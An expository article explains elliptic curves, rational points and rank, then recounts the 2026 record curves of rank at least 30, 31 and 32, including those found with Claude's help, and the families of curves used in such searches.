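# The elliptic curves of rank at least 30 and 31 found with Claude in August 2026

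## Elliptic curves, rational points and rank

In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find two elliptic curves of higher rank than any published before (Bischoff 2026, *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*). A curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard on 20 August, and one of rank at least 31 followed on 23 August.

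An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers). The curve must be smooth, with no point where it crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. This holds exactly when 4A³ + 27B² is not zero, which excludes y² = x³, for example, because it has a sharp tip at (0, 0). A rational point is a solution whose x and y are both rational. For example, (3, 5) is a rational point on y² = x³ − 2, since 25 = 27 − 2. The rank of a curve is a whole number that measures how abundant its rational points are.

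The rational points of simpler equations are well understood. Those on the circle x² + y² = 1 are (−1, 0) and the points ((1 − t²)/(1 + t²), 2t/(1 + t²)), one for each fraction t. For curves more complicated than elliptic curves (those of genus two or more, where genus is the usual measure of complexity), Gerd Faltings proved in 1983 that the number of rational points is always finite. Elliptic curves lie between these cases, and some have finitely many rational points while others have infinitely many. Wiles (2022), in *The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer Conjecture*, calls this the most elusive of the three cases.

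### Adding points

A straight line meets an elliptic curve in three points, if a point of tangency counts twice. When two of the three are rational, so is the third. Suppose the line y = λx + ν passes through two rational points with x-coordinates x₁ and x₂, so that its slope λ is rational. Substituting the line into the equation of the curve gives a cubic equation in x whose three roots add up to λ². Two of the roots are x₁ and x₂, so the third is λ² − x₁ − x₂, which is also rational. If only one rational point is known, the tangent at that point can be used instead. Its slope is (3x₁² + A)/(2y₁), and x₁ counts as two of the three roots. Wiles writes that Diophantus used the tangent implicitly to get a second solution from a first, but that it was Fermat who realised that repeating the step can give infinitely many.

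The point P = (3, 5) lies on y² = x³ − 2. The tangent there has slope (3 · 9)/(2 · 5) = 27/10, so it meets the curve again at x = 729/100 − 3 − 3 = 129/100 and y = 5 + (27/10)(129/100 − 3) = 383/1000. This new point is on the curve because y² and x³ − 2 both equal 146689/1000000.

Number theorists define the sum of two points as the mirror image, across the x-axis, of the third point on their line. So P + P, or 2P, is (129/100, −383/1000). A vertical line meets the visible curve in only two points, so they also include a "point at infinity", written O, that lies on every vertical line. O acts as zero, so P + O = P, and the mirror image of P is −P. Three points on one line then always add up to O. With these rules the rational points form a group, which means that the sum of rational points is rational, every point has a negative, and the placement of brackets doesn't change a sum. The order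 of the terms doesn't matter either. *Elliptic curves* (Poonen, 2008) gives the addition as a five-step recipe that a computer can follow.

The line through P and 2P has slope 5383/1710 and leads to 3P = (164323/29241, −66234835/5000211). The denominators are 171² and 171³, just as those of 2P are 10² and 10³. An exercise in Conrad (2011), *Elliptic Curves Problem Set II*, is to show that the coordinates of every rational point on a curve y² = x³ + k, with k a nonzero whole number, have denominators that are the square and cube of the same whole number. Doubling 2P gives 4P, whose x-coordinate is 2340922881/58675600. The x-coordinates of P, 2P, 4P, 8P and 16P have numerators of 1, 3, 10, 38 and 150 digits, so each doubling multiplies the length by about four. In general, nP takes about n² times as many digits as P. The canonical height is a refined measure of a point's size for which the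 factor is exactly n².

### Torsion, rank and independence

Repeatedly adding a point to itself can stop producing new points. On y² = x³ − 25x, the tangent at (0, 0) is vertical, so (0, 0) + (0, 0) = O, and further additions only alternate between (0, 0) and O. A point that gives O when added to itself enough times is called a torsion point. Barry Mazur proved that an elliptic curve with rational coefficients has at most 16 rational torsion points, counting O.

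Torsion points are also easy to recognise. If A and B are whole numbers, then by a theorem of Lutz and Nagell every torsion point other than O has whole-number coordinates. The coordinates of 2P = (129/100, −383/1000) are not whole numbers, so neither 2P nor P is torsion. The multiples of P therefore never repeat, and the curve y² = x³ − 2 has infinitely many rational points. Only two of them, (3, 5) and (3, −5), have whole-number coordinates. Bachet de Méziriac asserted in 1621 that the equation has only one solution in positive whole numbers, and *Bachet and Mordell Curves*, a section of a number theory textbook, goes through Euler's nearly complete proof.

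An infinite set of points may still have a finite description. Louis Mordell proved in 1922 that on any elliptic curve with rational coefficients a finite number of rational points generate all the others by addition and subtraction. André Weil later generalised the result, which is why it usually goes by the name of the Mordell–Weil theorem. In symbols,

E(Q) ≅ E(Q)_tors ⊕ Z^r.

Here E(Q) is the group of rational points, E(Q)_tors is the finite group of torsion points, Z^r is the group of lists of r whole numbers, added entry by entry, and r is the rank. The curve therefore has r points P₁, …, P_r such that every rational point is n₁P₁ + … + n_rP_r + T for exactly one choice of the whole numbers n₁, …, n_r and the torsion point T.

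A curve of rank 0 has only torsion points. One example is y² + y = x³ − x², whose equation has a slightly longer form than those above. Its only rational points are (0, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0), (1, −1) and O.

On a curve of rank 1, every rational point is a multiple of one fixed point plus a torsion point. The curve y² = x³ − 25x has rank 1; the fixed point can be (−4, 6), and the four torsion points are O, (0, 0), (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Adding (0, 0) to (−4, 6), for example, gives (25/4, 75/8). The curve has infinitely many rational points precisely because some right-angled triangle with rational sides has area 5. One such triangle has sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6. Fibonacci was challenged to find such a triangle at the court of Frederick II, and he did.

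The curve y² = x³ + 17 has rank 2. Every rational point on it is mP + nQ for exactly one pair of whole numbers m and n, where P = (−2, 3) and Q = (2, 5), so the points correspond to the crossings of an infinite grid. For example, (8, −23) is 2P and (4, 9) is P − Q. On a curve of rank 30, the grid has 30 dimensions, and specifying a rational point requires 30 whole numbers and a torsion point. On the curve of 23 August, *curve #302* on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, O is the only torsion point, so the whole numbers alone are enough.

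Curves of rank 1, 2 and 30 all have infinitely many rational points, but the number of points up to a given size depends on the rank. The number of digits needed to write mP + nQ grows like a quadratic expression in m and n, and the same is true for combinations of more points. On a curve of rank r, the number of points that fit into D digits therefore grows like D to the power r/2. Once D is large, doubling it roughly doubles the number of points on a curve of rank 2 and multiplies the number on a curve of rank 30 by roughly 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

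Points are independent when the only whole-number combination of them that equals O is the one with every coefficient zero. If any other combination equals a torsion point, the points are not independent, because some multiple of that combination is O. On y² = x³ + 17, the points (−2, 3) and (2, 5) are independent. The three points (−2, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 9) are not, because the first is the sum of the other two. This relation is visible in a drawing, where (−2, 3), (2, −5) and (4, −9) lie on the line y = −2x − 1.

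The rank of a curve is the largest number of independent points it has, just as the dimension of a space is the largest number of independent directions in it. Exhibiting 30 independent rational points therefore proves that the rank is at least 30. The points need not generate the whole group. On a curve of rank 1 with generator P, for example, the point 2P is independent by itself, but P is not one of its multiples. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, a challenge problem for AI systems, required the coefficients of a curve and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points. Independence is usually tested by computing a single determinant, the regulator, from canonical heights, because there are infinitely many combinations of points and they cannot all be checked one at a time.

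### Discriminant, conductor and naive height

Two curves of the same rank can differ enormously in size, and finding a small curve of high rank is an achievement in itself. People compare curves by their discriminant, conductor and naive height, among other measures. All three refer to the curve's minimal equation with whole-number coefficients. That equation often has extra terms in xy, y or x². For example, the equation for the curve of 20 August, *curve #273* on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, has a term in xy.

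The discriminant of y² = x³ + Ax + B is Δ = −16(4A³ + 27B²). For y² = x³ − 25x it is 1,000,000, or 2⁶ · 5⁶. Its prime factors, 2 and 5, are the primes at which the curve "reduces badly", meaning that it stops being smooth. Reducing a curve modulo a prime p means replacing its coefficients with their remainders on division by p and looking for solutions among the remainders 0, 1, …, p − 1. Modulo 3 the equation becomes y² = x³ − x, which is still smooth and has four points: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and O. Modulo 5 it becomes y² = x³, which has a sharp tip. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses curves over finite fields, which are number systems like these remainders. Every curve over a finite field has finitely many points, so record ranks over the rational numbers do not weaken the cryptography.

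The conductor N has the same prime factors as the discriminant but usually much smaller exponents. A prime has exponent 1 if the reduced curve crosses itself and 2 if it has a tip, though a tip can give the primes 2 and 3 larger exponents. The conductor of y² = x³ − 25x is 800 = 2⁵ · 5². The gap between conductor and discriminant can be far wider. One curve in the LMFDB, an online database of number theory, has conductor 2 · 3 · 5² · 31 = 4650, while its discriminant, ignoring the sign, is 2³ · 3¹² · 5⁷ · 31, about ten trillion.

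Naive height measures the size of a curve's coefficients on a logarithmic scale. When y² = x³ + Ax + B is already the curve's minimal equation, the height is the natural logarithm of the larger of |48A|³ and (864B)². For y² = x³ − 2 this gives ln(1728²), about 14.9, and for y² = x³ − 25x it gives ln(1200³), about 21.3. The curve of 23 August has a naive height of about 468, the logarithm of a number with 204 digits.

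### Why the rank is hard to find

A computer can quickly find the torsion points of a given curve. Poonen writes that no one knows whether an algorithm exists for computing the rank. This question is equivalent to asking whether an algorithm can decide, for every cubic equation in two unknowns, if it has a rational solution.

Mathematicians bound the rank from both sides. Finding independent points raises the lower bound, and a method called descent, which goes back to Fermat, lowers the upper bound. If the two bounds meet, the rank is known. Descent is guaranteed to make them meet only if a certain part of another group attached to the curve, the Tate–Shafarevich group, is finite. Number theorists conjecture that the whole group is always finite but have proved it only in some cases. As the Harvard lecture notes *Mordell's Theorem* describe, they therefore have a procedure that should work,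 but nobody has proved that it stops for every curve. According to Wiles, a proof of the refined form of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture would change this by giving an effective way to find generators.

The lower bound is also difficult, because a curve with small coefficients can have huge generators. Poonen gives the example 1063y² = x³ − x, a curve of rank 1. Apart from torsion, a single point generates all its rational points. The x-coordinate of that point is q²/1063, where q is a fraction with a 53-digit numerator and a 51-digit denominator. A search through fractions in order of size would take far too long to reach it. Noam Elkies, a Harvard number theorist, found the point in 1994 using a special construction that works for curves of rank 1.

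High rank also seems to be very rare. Number theorists expect almost all elliptic curves to have rank 0 or 1, but this is still a conjecture, although Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* describes it as known. If it is true, a curve picked at random will almost certainly not have rank 30. No one knows whether ranks have a maximum, so a searcher cannot be certain in advance that a curve of the next rank exists. Even after someone finds a high-rank curve, its exact rank usually remains unproven. According to MathWorld's *Elliptic Curve Rank*, 20 is the largest rank anyone has determined exactly without relying on an unproved conjecture. For the curves found in August 2026, the proven results are lower bounds of 30 and 31.

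## The record curves of 2026

At the start of August 2026, the published record was still the curve of rank at least 29 that Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun had announced two years earlier. By mid-October the record was 32. The new curves appeared on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, a public website that grew from a few hundred entries in August to more than four thousand by October.

### The leaderboard

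The NSF Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM), which has a grant from the US National Science Foundation, runs the leaderboard. Its source code is public, and people log in through the code-hosting site GitHub. A submission contains a curve and a list of independent points on it, which the site calls a witness. Five whole numbers specify the curve. They are the coefficients a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ and a₆ in the equation

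y² + a₁xy + a₃y = x³ + a₂x² + a₄x + a₆.

The leaderboard lists the rank of a curve with 30 independent points as "≥ 30". Statements about the exact rank, which depend on unproved conjectures, go into a commentary that logged-in users can edit. Each curve has its own page, which lists the independent points, the conductor, the discriminant, the primes of bad reduction, the regulator and the time of submission to the second.

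The leaderboard is meant to find small elliptic curves of high rank, so it orders curves by size as well as by rank. A star marks the smallest listed curve of at least a given rank. Someone can therefore set a record without raising the highest known rank, and a curve of rank 31 can take a star from a larger curve of rank 30. There are separate stars for naive height, conductor, discriminant and Faltings height.

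The Faltings height is computed from the curve's points with complex coordinates, which form a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. Cutting this surface open along two loops gives a parallelogram. The curve's minimal equation fixes the area of the parallelogram, and the Faltings height is minus half the natural logarithm of that area. Curves with large coefficients generally have a tiny parallelogram, so their Faltings height is large.

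### Rank 30 on 20 August, rank 31 on 23 August

At 08:10:53 UTC on 20 August 2026 someone using the name "ranksunbounded" submitted curve #273:

y² + xy = x³ − 201769035260418549083594900060734240952308696994802735114305555x + 1151107939141058565733479426024323225135665982951300586808823640527729578307228357301072889377

The username is one possible answer to the open question of whether ranks have a maximum. The attribution to Claude, working with Alpöge and Howell, came later, as MathWorld records. The site at first dropped one of the submitted points without warning, possibly because of a bug in the code that reads submissions. The page now has all 30 points and was last updated at 11:24 UTC the same day.

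Of the 30 points, 19 have whole-number coordinates. The shortest x-coordinate is 20802191136944676997135829374, which has 29 digits. The longest is a fraction with a 40-digit numerator and the denominator 398521369, which is 19963². The y-coordinate of that point has the denominator 19963³. These denominators are a square and a cube, as in the multiples of (3, 5) on y² = x³ − 2.

Howell submitted curve #302 three and a half days after the first, at 20:02:58 UTC on 23 August:

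y² + xy + y = x³ + x² − 1284727764113567728281797636015784768866707681415849262157224232063x + 560368321454261339256859338901915312332769858684945406858043869199456710681989058863306170127006181

This time the submission named its finders from the start. The commentary on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard credits Claude, Alpöge and Howell, in that order. The page lists 31 independent points, 18 of which have whole-number coordinates.

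Epoch AI then marked its challenge problem as solved and named an internal Anthropic model as the first AI system to solve it. The problem's description had included a caution that curves of rank 30 might not exist, although most people thought that unlikely. The German magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft covered both curves on 25 August, under *Zahlentheorie*. Bischoff's article in Scientific American appeared on 16 September, which is probably why some English-language accounts date the discoveries to September.

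The two curves compare as follows. The last figure in each conductor and discriminant entry is the natural logarithm of the absolute value.

| | Curve #273 | Curve #302 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | at least 30 | at least 31 |
| Naive height | 442.0854 | 468.2771 |
| Faltings height | 34.7705 | 36.7425 |
| Conductor | 2.38 × 10¹⁴⁷ (339.3) | 9.06 × 10¹⁶² (375.2) |
| Discriminant | −4.67 × 10¹⁸⁷ (432.1) | 5.70 × 10¹⁹⁶ (453.0) |
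| Primes of bad reduction | 14 | 20 |

Anyone can recompute the naive height and the discriminant from the equation. For a curve of the form y² + xy = x³ + ax + b, the naive height is the natural logarithm of the larger of |1 − 48a|³ and (1 − 72a + 864b)². These replace |48A|³ and (864B)², which are used for the shorter form y² = x³ + Ax + B. For #273 the two quantities are about 9.08 × 10¹⁹¹ and 9.89 × 10¹⁹¹, so the naive height is 442.09. Since a is negative, 1 − 48a is positive, and the discriminant is the first quantity minus the second, divided by 1728, or about −4.67 × 10¹⁸⁷.

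For #302 the corresponding quantities are both about 2.3 × 10²⁰³ and differ by only one part in 2,400. They nearly cancel when subtracted, so the discriminant is small for a curve with such large coefficients. Its logarithm is 15.2 below the naive height, compared with 10.0 below for #273. When drawn, #273 is a single unbroken branch because its discriminant is negative, while #302 has a branch and a separate oval because its discriminant is positive.

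Curve #273 has bad reduction at 14 primes. Thirteen of them have at most 11 digits, and the largest has 119. The conductor is the product of these primes, each taken once, so the curve crosses itself modulo each one and never has a cusp there. Curve #302 has bad reduction at 20 primes, including every prime up to 41 except 17 and 31. Its conductor is the product of these primes with 5 taken twice, so the curve has a cusp modulo 5.

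Going from rank 30 to rank 31 in this way produced a much larger curve. The conductor of #302 is nearly four quadrillion times that of #273, and the two long coefficients in its equation have 67 and 99 digits, compared with 63 and 94. On the day of its submission, #302 was the only known curve of rank 31, so it was also the smallest by every measure on the leaderboard.

### The rank 30 curve that Elkies and Klagsbrun already had

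Curve #273 was the first published curve of rank 30 but not the first that anyone found. Elkies and Klagsbrun had found another in September 2025 and had not announced it. Elkies did so on 29 August 2026, nine days after #273 appeared, in a message to the Number Theory List, an email list for specialists. On the leaderboard it is curve #398:

y² + xy = x³ − 12892599774455576272301592959047823530919513428112484011550x + 560755046348395412977088824999503890617558856687636981223935662848386484980312656296132

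The September 2025 date depends on the finders' own account, because nothing about the curve was public at the time. MathWorld accepts the date, and *Elliptic Curve Rank Growth in Multi-Quadratic Extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) lists the curve under 2025. The date affects who found a rank 30 curve first. The order of publication is clear because the leaderboard records the submission time of #273 to the second.

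The earlier curve, #398, is also much smaller. MathWorld gives ln N ≈ 304.984 and ln |Δ| ≈ 400.921 for #398, where N is the conductor and Δ the discriminant, and 339.348 and 432.125 for #273. The conductor of #273 is therefore about 840 trillion times that of #398, and its discriminant is about 36 trillion times as large. The naive height of #398, calculated from its equation, is about 413.0, compared with 442.1 for #273 and 436.0 for the rank 29 curve that the same two mathematicians had announced in 2024. #398 came about a year after the rank 29 curve and has one more independent point and shorter coefficients.

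Elkies's message was mainly about size, and its title announces records for N and |Δ| at ranks 27 to 30. One of its other curves, #400, has rank at least 28, with ln N ≈ 274.493 and ln |Δ| ≈ 354.248. Elkies's rank 28 curve of 2006, which held the overall rank record for 18 years, has ln |Δ| ≈ 381.2, so |Δ| is about 500 billion times smaller for #400.

Elkies also wrote about AI that month, in the acknowledgements of *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026), a paper on a family of curves. Elkies reports writing the text without AI assistance, but news of #273 and of AI-assisted work by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein prompted Elkies to write it. The statement covers only that paper, not how Elkies and Klagsbrun found #398, although they date that find to eleven months before anyone published a curve found with Claude.

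### Smaller curves of rank 31

The rank 31 curve of 23 August soon lost its records for size. Ritik Jain and Samuel Li found several more curves of rank at least 31, all with smaller conductors, according to Costa and Lozano-Robledo. They print one of Jain's, which is #3900 on the leaderboard:

y² + xy = x³ − 39404268000900982457292816039978170606307632627450684342785x + 2997223020358184102418272927836805009460400569254235987488402348399480349577137103225097

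The long coefficients of Jain's curve have 59 and 88 digits, compared with 67 and 99 for #302. Its naive height is about 416.4, and ln |Δ| is about 404.2. The curve is smaller than #273 by both measures, although it has at least one more independent point. It is only slightly larger than #398, the rank 30 curve of Elkies and Klagsbrun.

The leaderboard appears to number its curves in order of submission. If so, #3900 arrived after the announcement of #398 on 29 August and before #4239 on 15 October. Users added nearly 4,000 curves in the seven and a half weeks after #302, which suggests that many people and computers were now at work. Most of these curves cannot have been records for the highest rank, but the leaderboard has separate stars for each rank and each measure of size, so there are many other records to aim for.

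### Rank 32

Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li took the overall record on 15 October 2026 with curve #4239, which has rank at least 32:

y² + xy = x³ − 28623928991398919165500467001947502452240040593445344054331428726899413x + 1636638097022027963025086119463360482368875730889253334875693440181143871885452358966522018914326964558817

The curve of 23 August had held the record for just over seven weeks. Andrej Dujella, who has long kept tables of rank records at the University of Zagreb, lists 32 independent points for the new curve in *Rank ≥ 32*. Thirty of them have whole-number coordinates, and the other two have x-coordinates with denominators 9 and 4. The new curve has longer coefficients than #302, but its points are simpler, since 13 of the 31 points in the witness for #302 have fractional coordinates.

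A second group has reached rank 32. The main table, Dujella's *High rank elliptic curves with prescribed torsion*, credits the record both to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li and to Butler, Combes and Levav-Porat, with the year 2026 for each. On 17 October theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, described #4239 as the only known example of its rank, so the second group's curve probably became public later. On 25 November the table still had no rank above 32.

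It is less clear how the two groups found their curves than when they found them. Costa and Lozano-Robledo name the finders of each record curve but don't describe the searches. They mention Claude's help with the first rank 31 curve but no AI system in connection with the curves of Jain, Li, Elkies and Klagsbrun. This is only weak evidence that the later searches didn't use AI, because credits often omit such help. For example, Dujella lists curve #302 under Alpöge and Howell alone in *Rank ≥ 31*, although the curve's own page on the leaderboard lists Claude first. The two mathematicians who held the record before August are among the three credited with regaining it with #4239.

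Dujella's main table has one row for each of the 15 possible torsion groups of an elliptic curve with rational coefficients, and the entry is the highest rank known for curves with exactly that torsion group. The overall record of 32 is for curves whose only torsion point is O. The next highest entry is 22, for curves with one further torsion point, and Li set that record in 2026 as well. Requiring more torsion points restricts the choice of curves, and for the largest torsion group, with 16 points, the highest known rank is only 3. Eleven of the 15 rows list a result from 2026. Five of these list only results from 2026, and in the other six the new results match a rank that somebody had reached earlier.

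### Higher ranks with square roots

All these records are for points with rational coordinates. A curve can have more independent points if coordinates of the form u + v√D are allowed, where D is a fixed number and u and v are rational. For a curve y² = x³ + Ax + B, the extra points come from a second curve, Dy² = x³ + Ax + B, called the quadratic twist by D. If (x, y) is a rational point on the twist, then (x, y√D) is a point on the original curve. The rank with √D allowed is the sum of the ranks of the two curves.

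Costa and Lozano-Robledo apply this to #4239. They cite a recent preprint that gives a 411-digit number D for which the twist has rank at least 2. Allowing √D therefore raises the lower bound on the rank from 32 to 34. The parity conjecture gives a rule for whether a rank is even or odd. If it is true, the rank of this twist is odd, so it is at least 3 and the total is at least 35.

In 2025 Elkies found that a far smaller curve, y² = x³ − 908800736629952526116772283648363, has rank at least 17. Curves with no term in x have an additional symmetry when coordinates can include √−3, and their rank doubles, so this curve also has rank at least 34 there.

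The method of Costa and Lozano-Robledo allows several square roots at once. For every whole number n, it gives n square roots that together raise the rank of #4239 to at least 32 + n. The rank can be made as high as one likes, but only because the number system grows with n. The record over the rational numbers remains 32.

### The first curve of a given rank is rarely the smallest

The next table lists the record curves alongside some smaller ones of the same rank. Li's curve of rank 29 also dates from 2026. The naive heights and discriminants can be computed from the equations. For some ranks, the leaderboard may contain even smaller curves.

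| Rank at least | Curve | Finders | Made public | Naive height | Logarithm of discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | – | Elkies | 2006 | 393.6 | 381.2 |
| 29 | – | Elkies, Klagsbrun | August 2024 | 436.0 | 425.4 |
| 29 | – | Li | 2026 | 367.0 | 357.6 |
| 30 | #273 | Claude, Alpöge, Howell | 20 August 2026 | 442.1 | 432.1 |
| 30 | #398 | Elkies, Klagsbrun | 29 August 2026 | 413.0 | 400.9 |
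| 31 | #302 | Claude, Alpöge, Howell | 23 August 2026 | 468.3 | 453.0 |
| 31 | #3900 | Jain | 2026 | 416.4 | 404.2 |
| 32 | #4239 | Elkies, Klagsbrun, Li | 15 October 2026 | 498.3 | 489.4 |

At ranks 29, 30 and 31, the first published curve was much larger than a later one. The difference in naive height is 69 at rank 29, 29 at rank 30 and 52 at rank 31. Someone who only wants to raise the record can accept a curve of any size, as long as a search can find its points. People have more reason to look for a small curve of the same rank once they know that the rank occurs.

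A higher rank does not always mean a larger curve in the table. Li's curve of rank 29 has a lower naive height than Elkies's rank 28 curve of 2006, and Jain's curve of rank 31 has a lower one than the rank 29 curve of 2024. Curve #4239 is by far the largest in the table. Its naive height is 82 above that of Jain's curve, though its rank is only one higher. Between #398 and #3900, the naive height rises by only about 3 for one more unit of rank. If rank 32 follows the pattern of the three ranks below it, much smaller curves of that rank are still to be found.

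## Starting from a family of curves with high rank

Searches for rank records start from a family of curves, because high rank seems too rare to find by testing random equations, and the points on a record curve have coordinates too long for a direct search. A family is an equation whose coefficients depend on a parameter t, together with several points whose coordinates also depend on t. Each value of t gives one curve, called a fibre, and nearly every fibre inherits the points. The standard strategy, as Elkies describes it in *K3 surfaces and elliptic fibrations in number theory* (2018), is to start from a family of moderately large rank and look for values of t at which new points appear.

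It is easy to construct a curve that passes through a few chosen points. The equation y² = x³ + a₂x² + a₄x + a₆ has three free coefficients, so choosing three points gives three linear equations for a₂, a₄ and a₆. For example, the points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 5) give a₂ = 6, a₄ = −4 and a₆ = 1. This is the model example in *Three lectures on elliptic surfaces and curves of high rank* (Elkies, 2007). For most choices the three points are independent, so infinitely many curves have rank at least 3, but reaching rank 10 or 17 takes much more ingenuity.

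### What happens to the points when t is fixed

The family

y² = x³ − t²x + t²

contains the points P = (t, t) and Q = (0, t), because the right-hand side equals t² at both x = t and x = 0. Billingsley (2021), in *An Extension to the Gusić-Tadić Specialization Criterion*, uses it as a running example. P and Q generate all the points whose coordinates are rational functions of t, meaning fractions of polynomials in t with rational coefficients. Q(t) is the symbol for these functions, so the family has rank 2 over Q(t).

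At t = 27 the equation becomes y² = x³ − 729x + 729, and the two points become (27, 27) and (0, 27). The curve has rank 2 and the points are still independent, but they no longer generate all the curve's rational points, because (27, 27) is twice the point (−9, 81).

At t = 2 the points are no longer independent. The curve is y² = x³ − 4x + 4, and doubling (2, 2) gives (0, 2), so Q = 2P and the rank is only 1. In the family, 2P is (t² − 2t, −t³ + 3t² − t). This can equal (0, t) only when t² − 2t = 0, so t must be 2, because t = 0 does not give an elliptic curve. Any other given relation between P and Q can also hold for only finitely many t, but there are infinitely many possible relations, and each could have its own exceptional values.

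Joseph Silverman proved in 1983 that independent points of a nonconstant family remain independent on the fibre for all but finitely many rational values of t. A family is nonconstant if no change of coordinates over Q(t) can turn it into a single fixed curve. For those t, the rank of the fibre is at least the rank of the family. André Néron had shown in 1952 that this happens for infinitely many t, and *Injectivity of the specialization homomorphism of elliptic curves* (2014) credits a 1985 master's thesis by Top with another proof of Silverman's stronger result, by extending Néron's techniques.

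Silverman's proof also gives a computable bound on the numerators and denominators of the exceptional t, though the bound may be too large to use. Billingsley knew of no nonconstant family for which anyone had found the complete list of exceptional t. Someone looking for a single record curve hardly needs this list, because they can compute the regulator of the points on that curve directly. The theorem is needed for statements about infinitely many curves.

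Independence is easier to transfer from a fibre to the family. A relation between points of the family would hold on every fibre, so if the points are independent on one fibre, they are independent on the family. *The rank of certain subfamilies of the elliptic curve Y²=X³−X+T²* (Tadić, 2012) uses this argument several times. The family there, y² = x³ − x + t², has rank 2 over Q(t) and includes the obvious points (0, t) and (1, t). Tadić also searched its fibres at whole numbers t up to 1.13 billion and at many fractions. The best fibre found, at t = 1118245045, has 11 independent points, nine more than the rank of the family.

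### The families behind the records up to 2000

Néron built his families from plane cubic curves. The cubics through eight given points form a family with one parameter t, and they all pass through a ninth point. With this ninth point as O, each cubic is an elliptic curve containing the original eight points, which are in general independent. Néron then replaced t by suitable functions of a new parameter to gain two more points and reached rank 10.

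Jean-François Mestre got to rank 11 in 1991 with an algebraic identity. Choose twelve numbers x₁, …, x₁₂ and write the product (X − x₁)(X − x₂)…(X − x₁₂) in the form

R(X)³ + A₂(X)R(X) + A₃(X),

where R has degree 4 and A₂ and A₃ have degrees at most 2 and 3. The product vanishes at each xᵢ, so the plane cubic Y³ + A₂(X)Y + A₃(X) = 0 contains the twelve points (xᵢ, R(xᵢ)). One of them serves as O, and the other eleven should be independent. The product can be written this way only if one polynomial of degree 5 in the twelve numbers is zero. Some obvious solutions of that condition make the eleven points dependent. Mestre found less obvious ones that keep them independent.

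The table gives the record ranks for nonconstant families over Q(t), from Elkies.

| Years | Record raised to | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 10 | Néron |
| 1991 | 12 | Mestre |
| 1994 | 13 | Nagao |
| 2000–2001 | 14 | Mestre and Kihara |
| 2006–2007 | 18 | Elkies |

Between 1992 and 2000, Mestre, Nagao, Fermigier, Kouya, and Martin and McMillen raised the record for a single curve from 14 to 15, 17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24. They all used Mestre's rank 11 family, though families of rank 12 and 13 were available for most of that time. The rank 11 family has simpler coefficients and more parameters, so it offers more small curves to try. Martin and McMillen's curve from 2000 has rank at least 24, which is at least 13 more than the family guarantees.

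### The limits for rational and K3 surfaces

The fibres of a family form a surface, and the type of surface limits the rank. Write the family as y² = x³ + A(t)x + B(t), where A and B are polynomials, simplified as far as possible. Let d be the smallest whole number for which A has degree at most 4d and B has degree at most 6d. If d = 1, the surface is a rational elliptic surface, as it is for both families above with two visible points. If d = 2, it is an elliptic K3 surface. For d ≥ 1, the rank over Q(t) is at most 10d − 2, which is 8 for rational surfaces and 18 for K3 surfaces.

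The limit comes from counting curves on the surface. Up to a suitable equivalence, these curves form a group, the Néron–Severi group, whose rank is at most 10d. In every family, a fibre and the curve formed by the points O of all the fibres give two independent elements. The others come either from points of the family or from degenerate fibres that break into several pieces, and a fibre with m pieces contributes m − 1 of them. In the family y² = x³ − t²x + t², the fibre at t = 0 has three pieces and the fibre at t = ∞ has five. They contribute 2 and 4 of the available 8, which leaves a rank of 2. Néron's rank 10 is consistent with the limit of 8, because replacing t by a function of a new parameter raises the degrees of A and B and therefore d.

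Over the rational numbers, Néron's construction already attains rank 8 on a rational surface. For K3 surfaces, rank 18 is possible if the points may have complex coefficients. Chahal, Meijer and Top published an example in 2000:

y² = x³ − 27(t¹² − 11t⁶ − 1).

The equation has rational coefficients, but some of the points needed to reach rank 18 do not.

A K3 surface of rank 18 over Q(t) would need to have no broken fibres and a Néron–Severi group of rank 20 in which every element comes from curves with rational equations. Matthias Schütt proved that the determinant of such a group, ignoring its sign, can only be 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 16, 19, 27, 28, 43, 67 or 163. The height pairing would turn the points of the family into a lattice, a regular grid in 18 dimensions, with one of these determinants. On a K3 surface without broken fibres, every point other than O has height at least 4, so any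 two grid points would be at least 2 apart. The determinant is the square of the volume per grid point, so a smaller determinant means that more points must fit in the same volume.

Even a determinant of 163 is too small for rank 18. Elkies points out that the grid would pack spheres in 18 dimensions more densely than any packing then known. The known upper limits on density did not rule this out, so he had to prove it impossible in another way. A K3 surface can sometimes be sliced into elliptic curves in several ways, and a complete list now confirms the result for the surface with determinant 163. In *The 167889 Even Lattices of Rank 18 and Discriminant 163* (2026), Elkies counts 167,889 ways to slice it, with ranks from 1 to 11, so none is close to 17 or 18.

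Rank 17 requires a Néron–Severi group of rank only 19. K3 surfaces with such a group come in one-parameter collections, and each surface in a collection corresponds to a point on a parameter curve. The determinant can be larger than 163, which leaves room for a grid with no short vectors. But the parameter curve must then have a suitable rational point, and Elkies found one when the determinant is 948. The parameter curve is

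u² = 16s⁶ − 19s⁴ + 88s² − 48.

The curve has genus two, so by Faltings's theorem it has only finitely many rational points. Some, such as those with s = ±2, are of no use because they correspond to surfaces whose Néron–Severi group has rank 20. The exceptional points are the four with s = ±14/13 and u = ±16064/2197. They all give the same surface, which has a family of rank 17.

### Elkies's family of rank 17

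This argument proved the family's existence before anyone had an equation for it. Quanta Magazine reports that Elkies had been studying K3 surfaces in the mid-2000s for reasons other than breaking rank records. He needed the equation to search for record curves.

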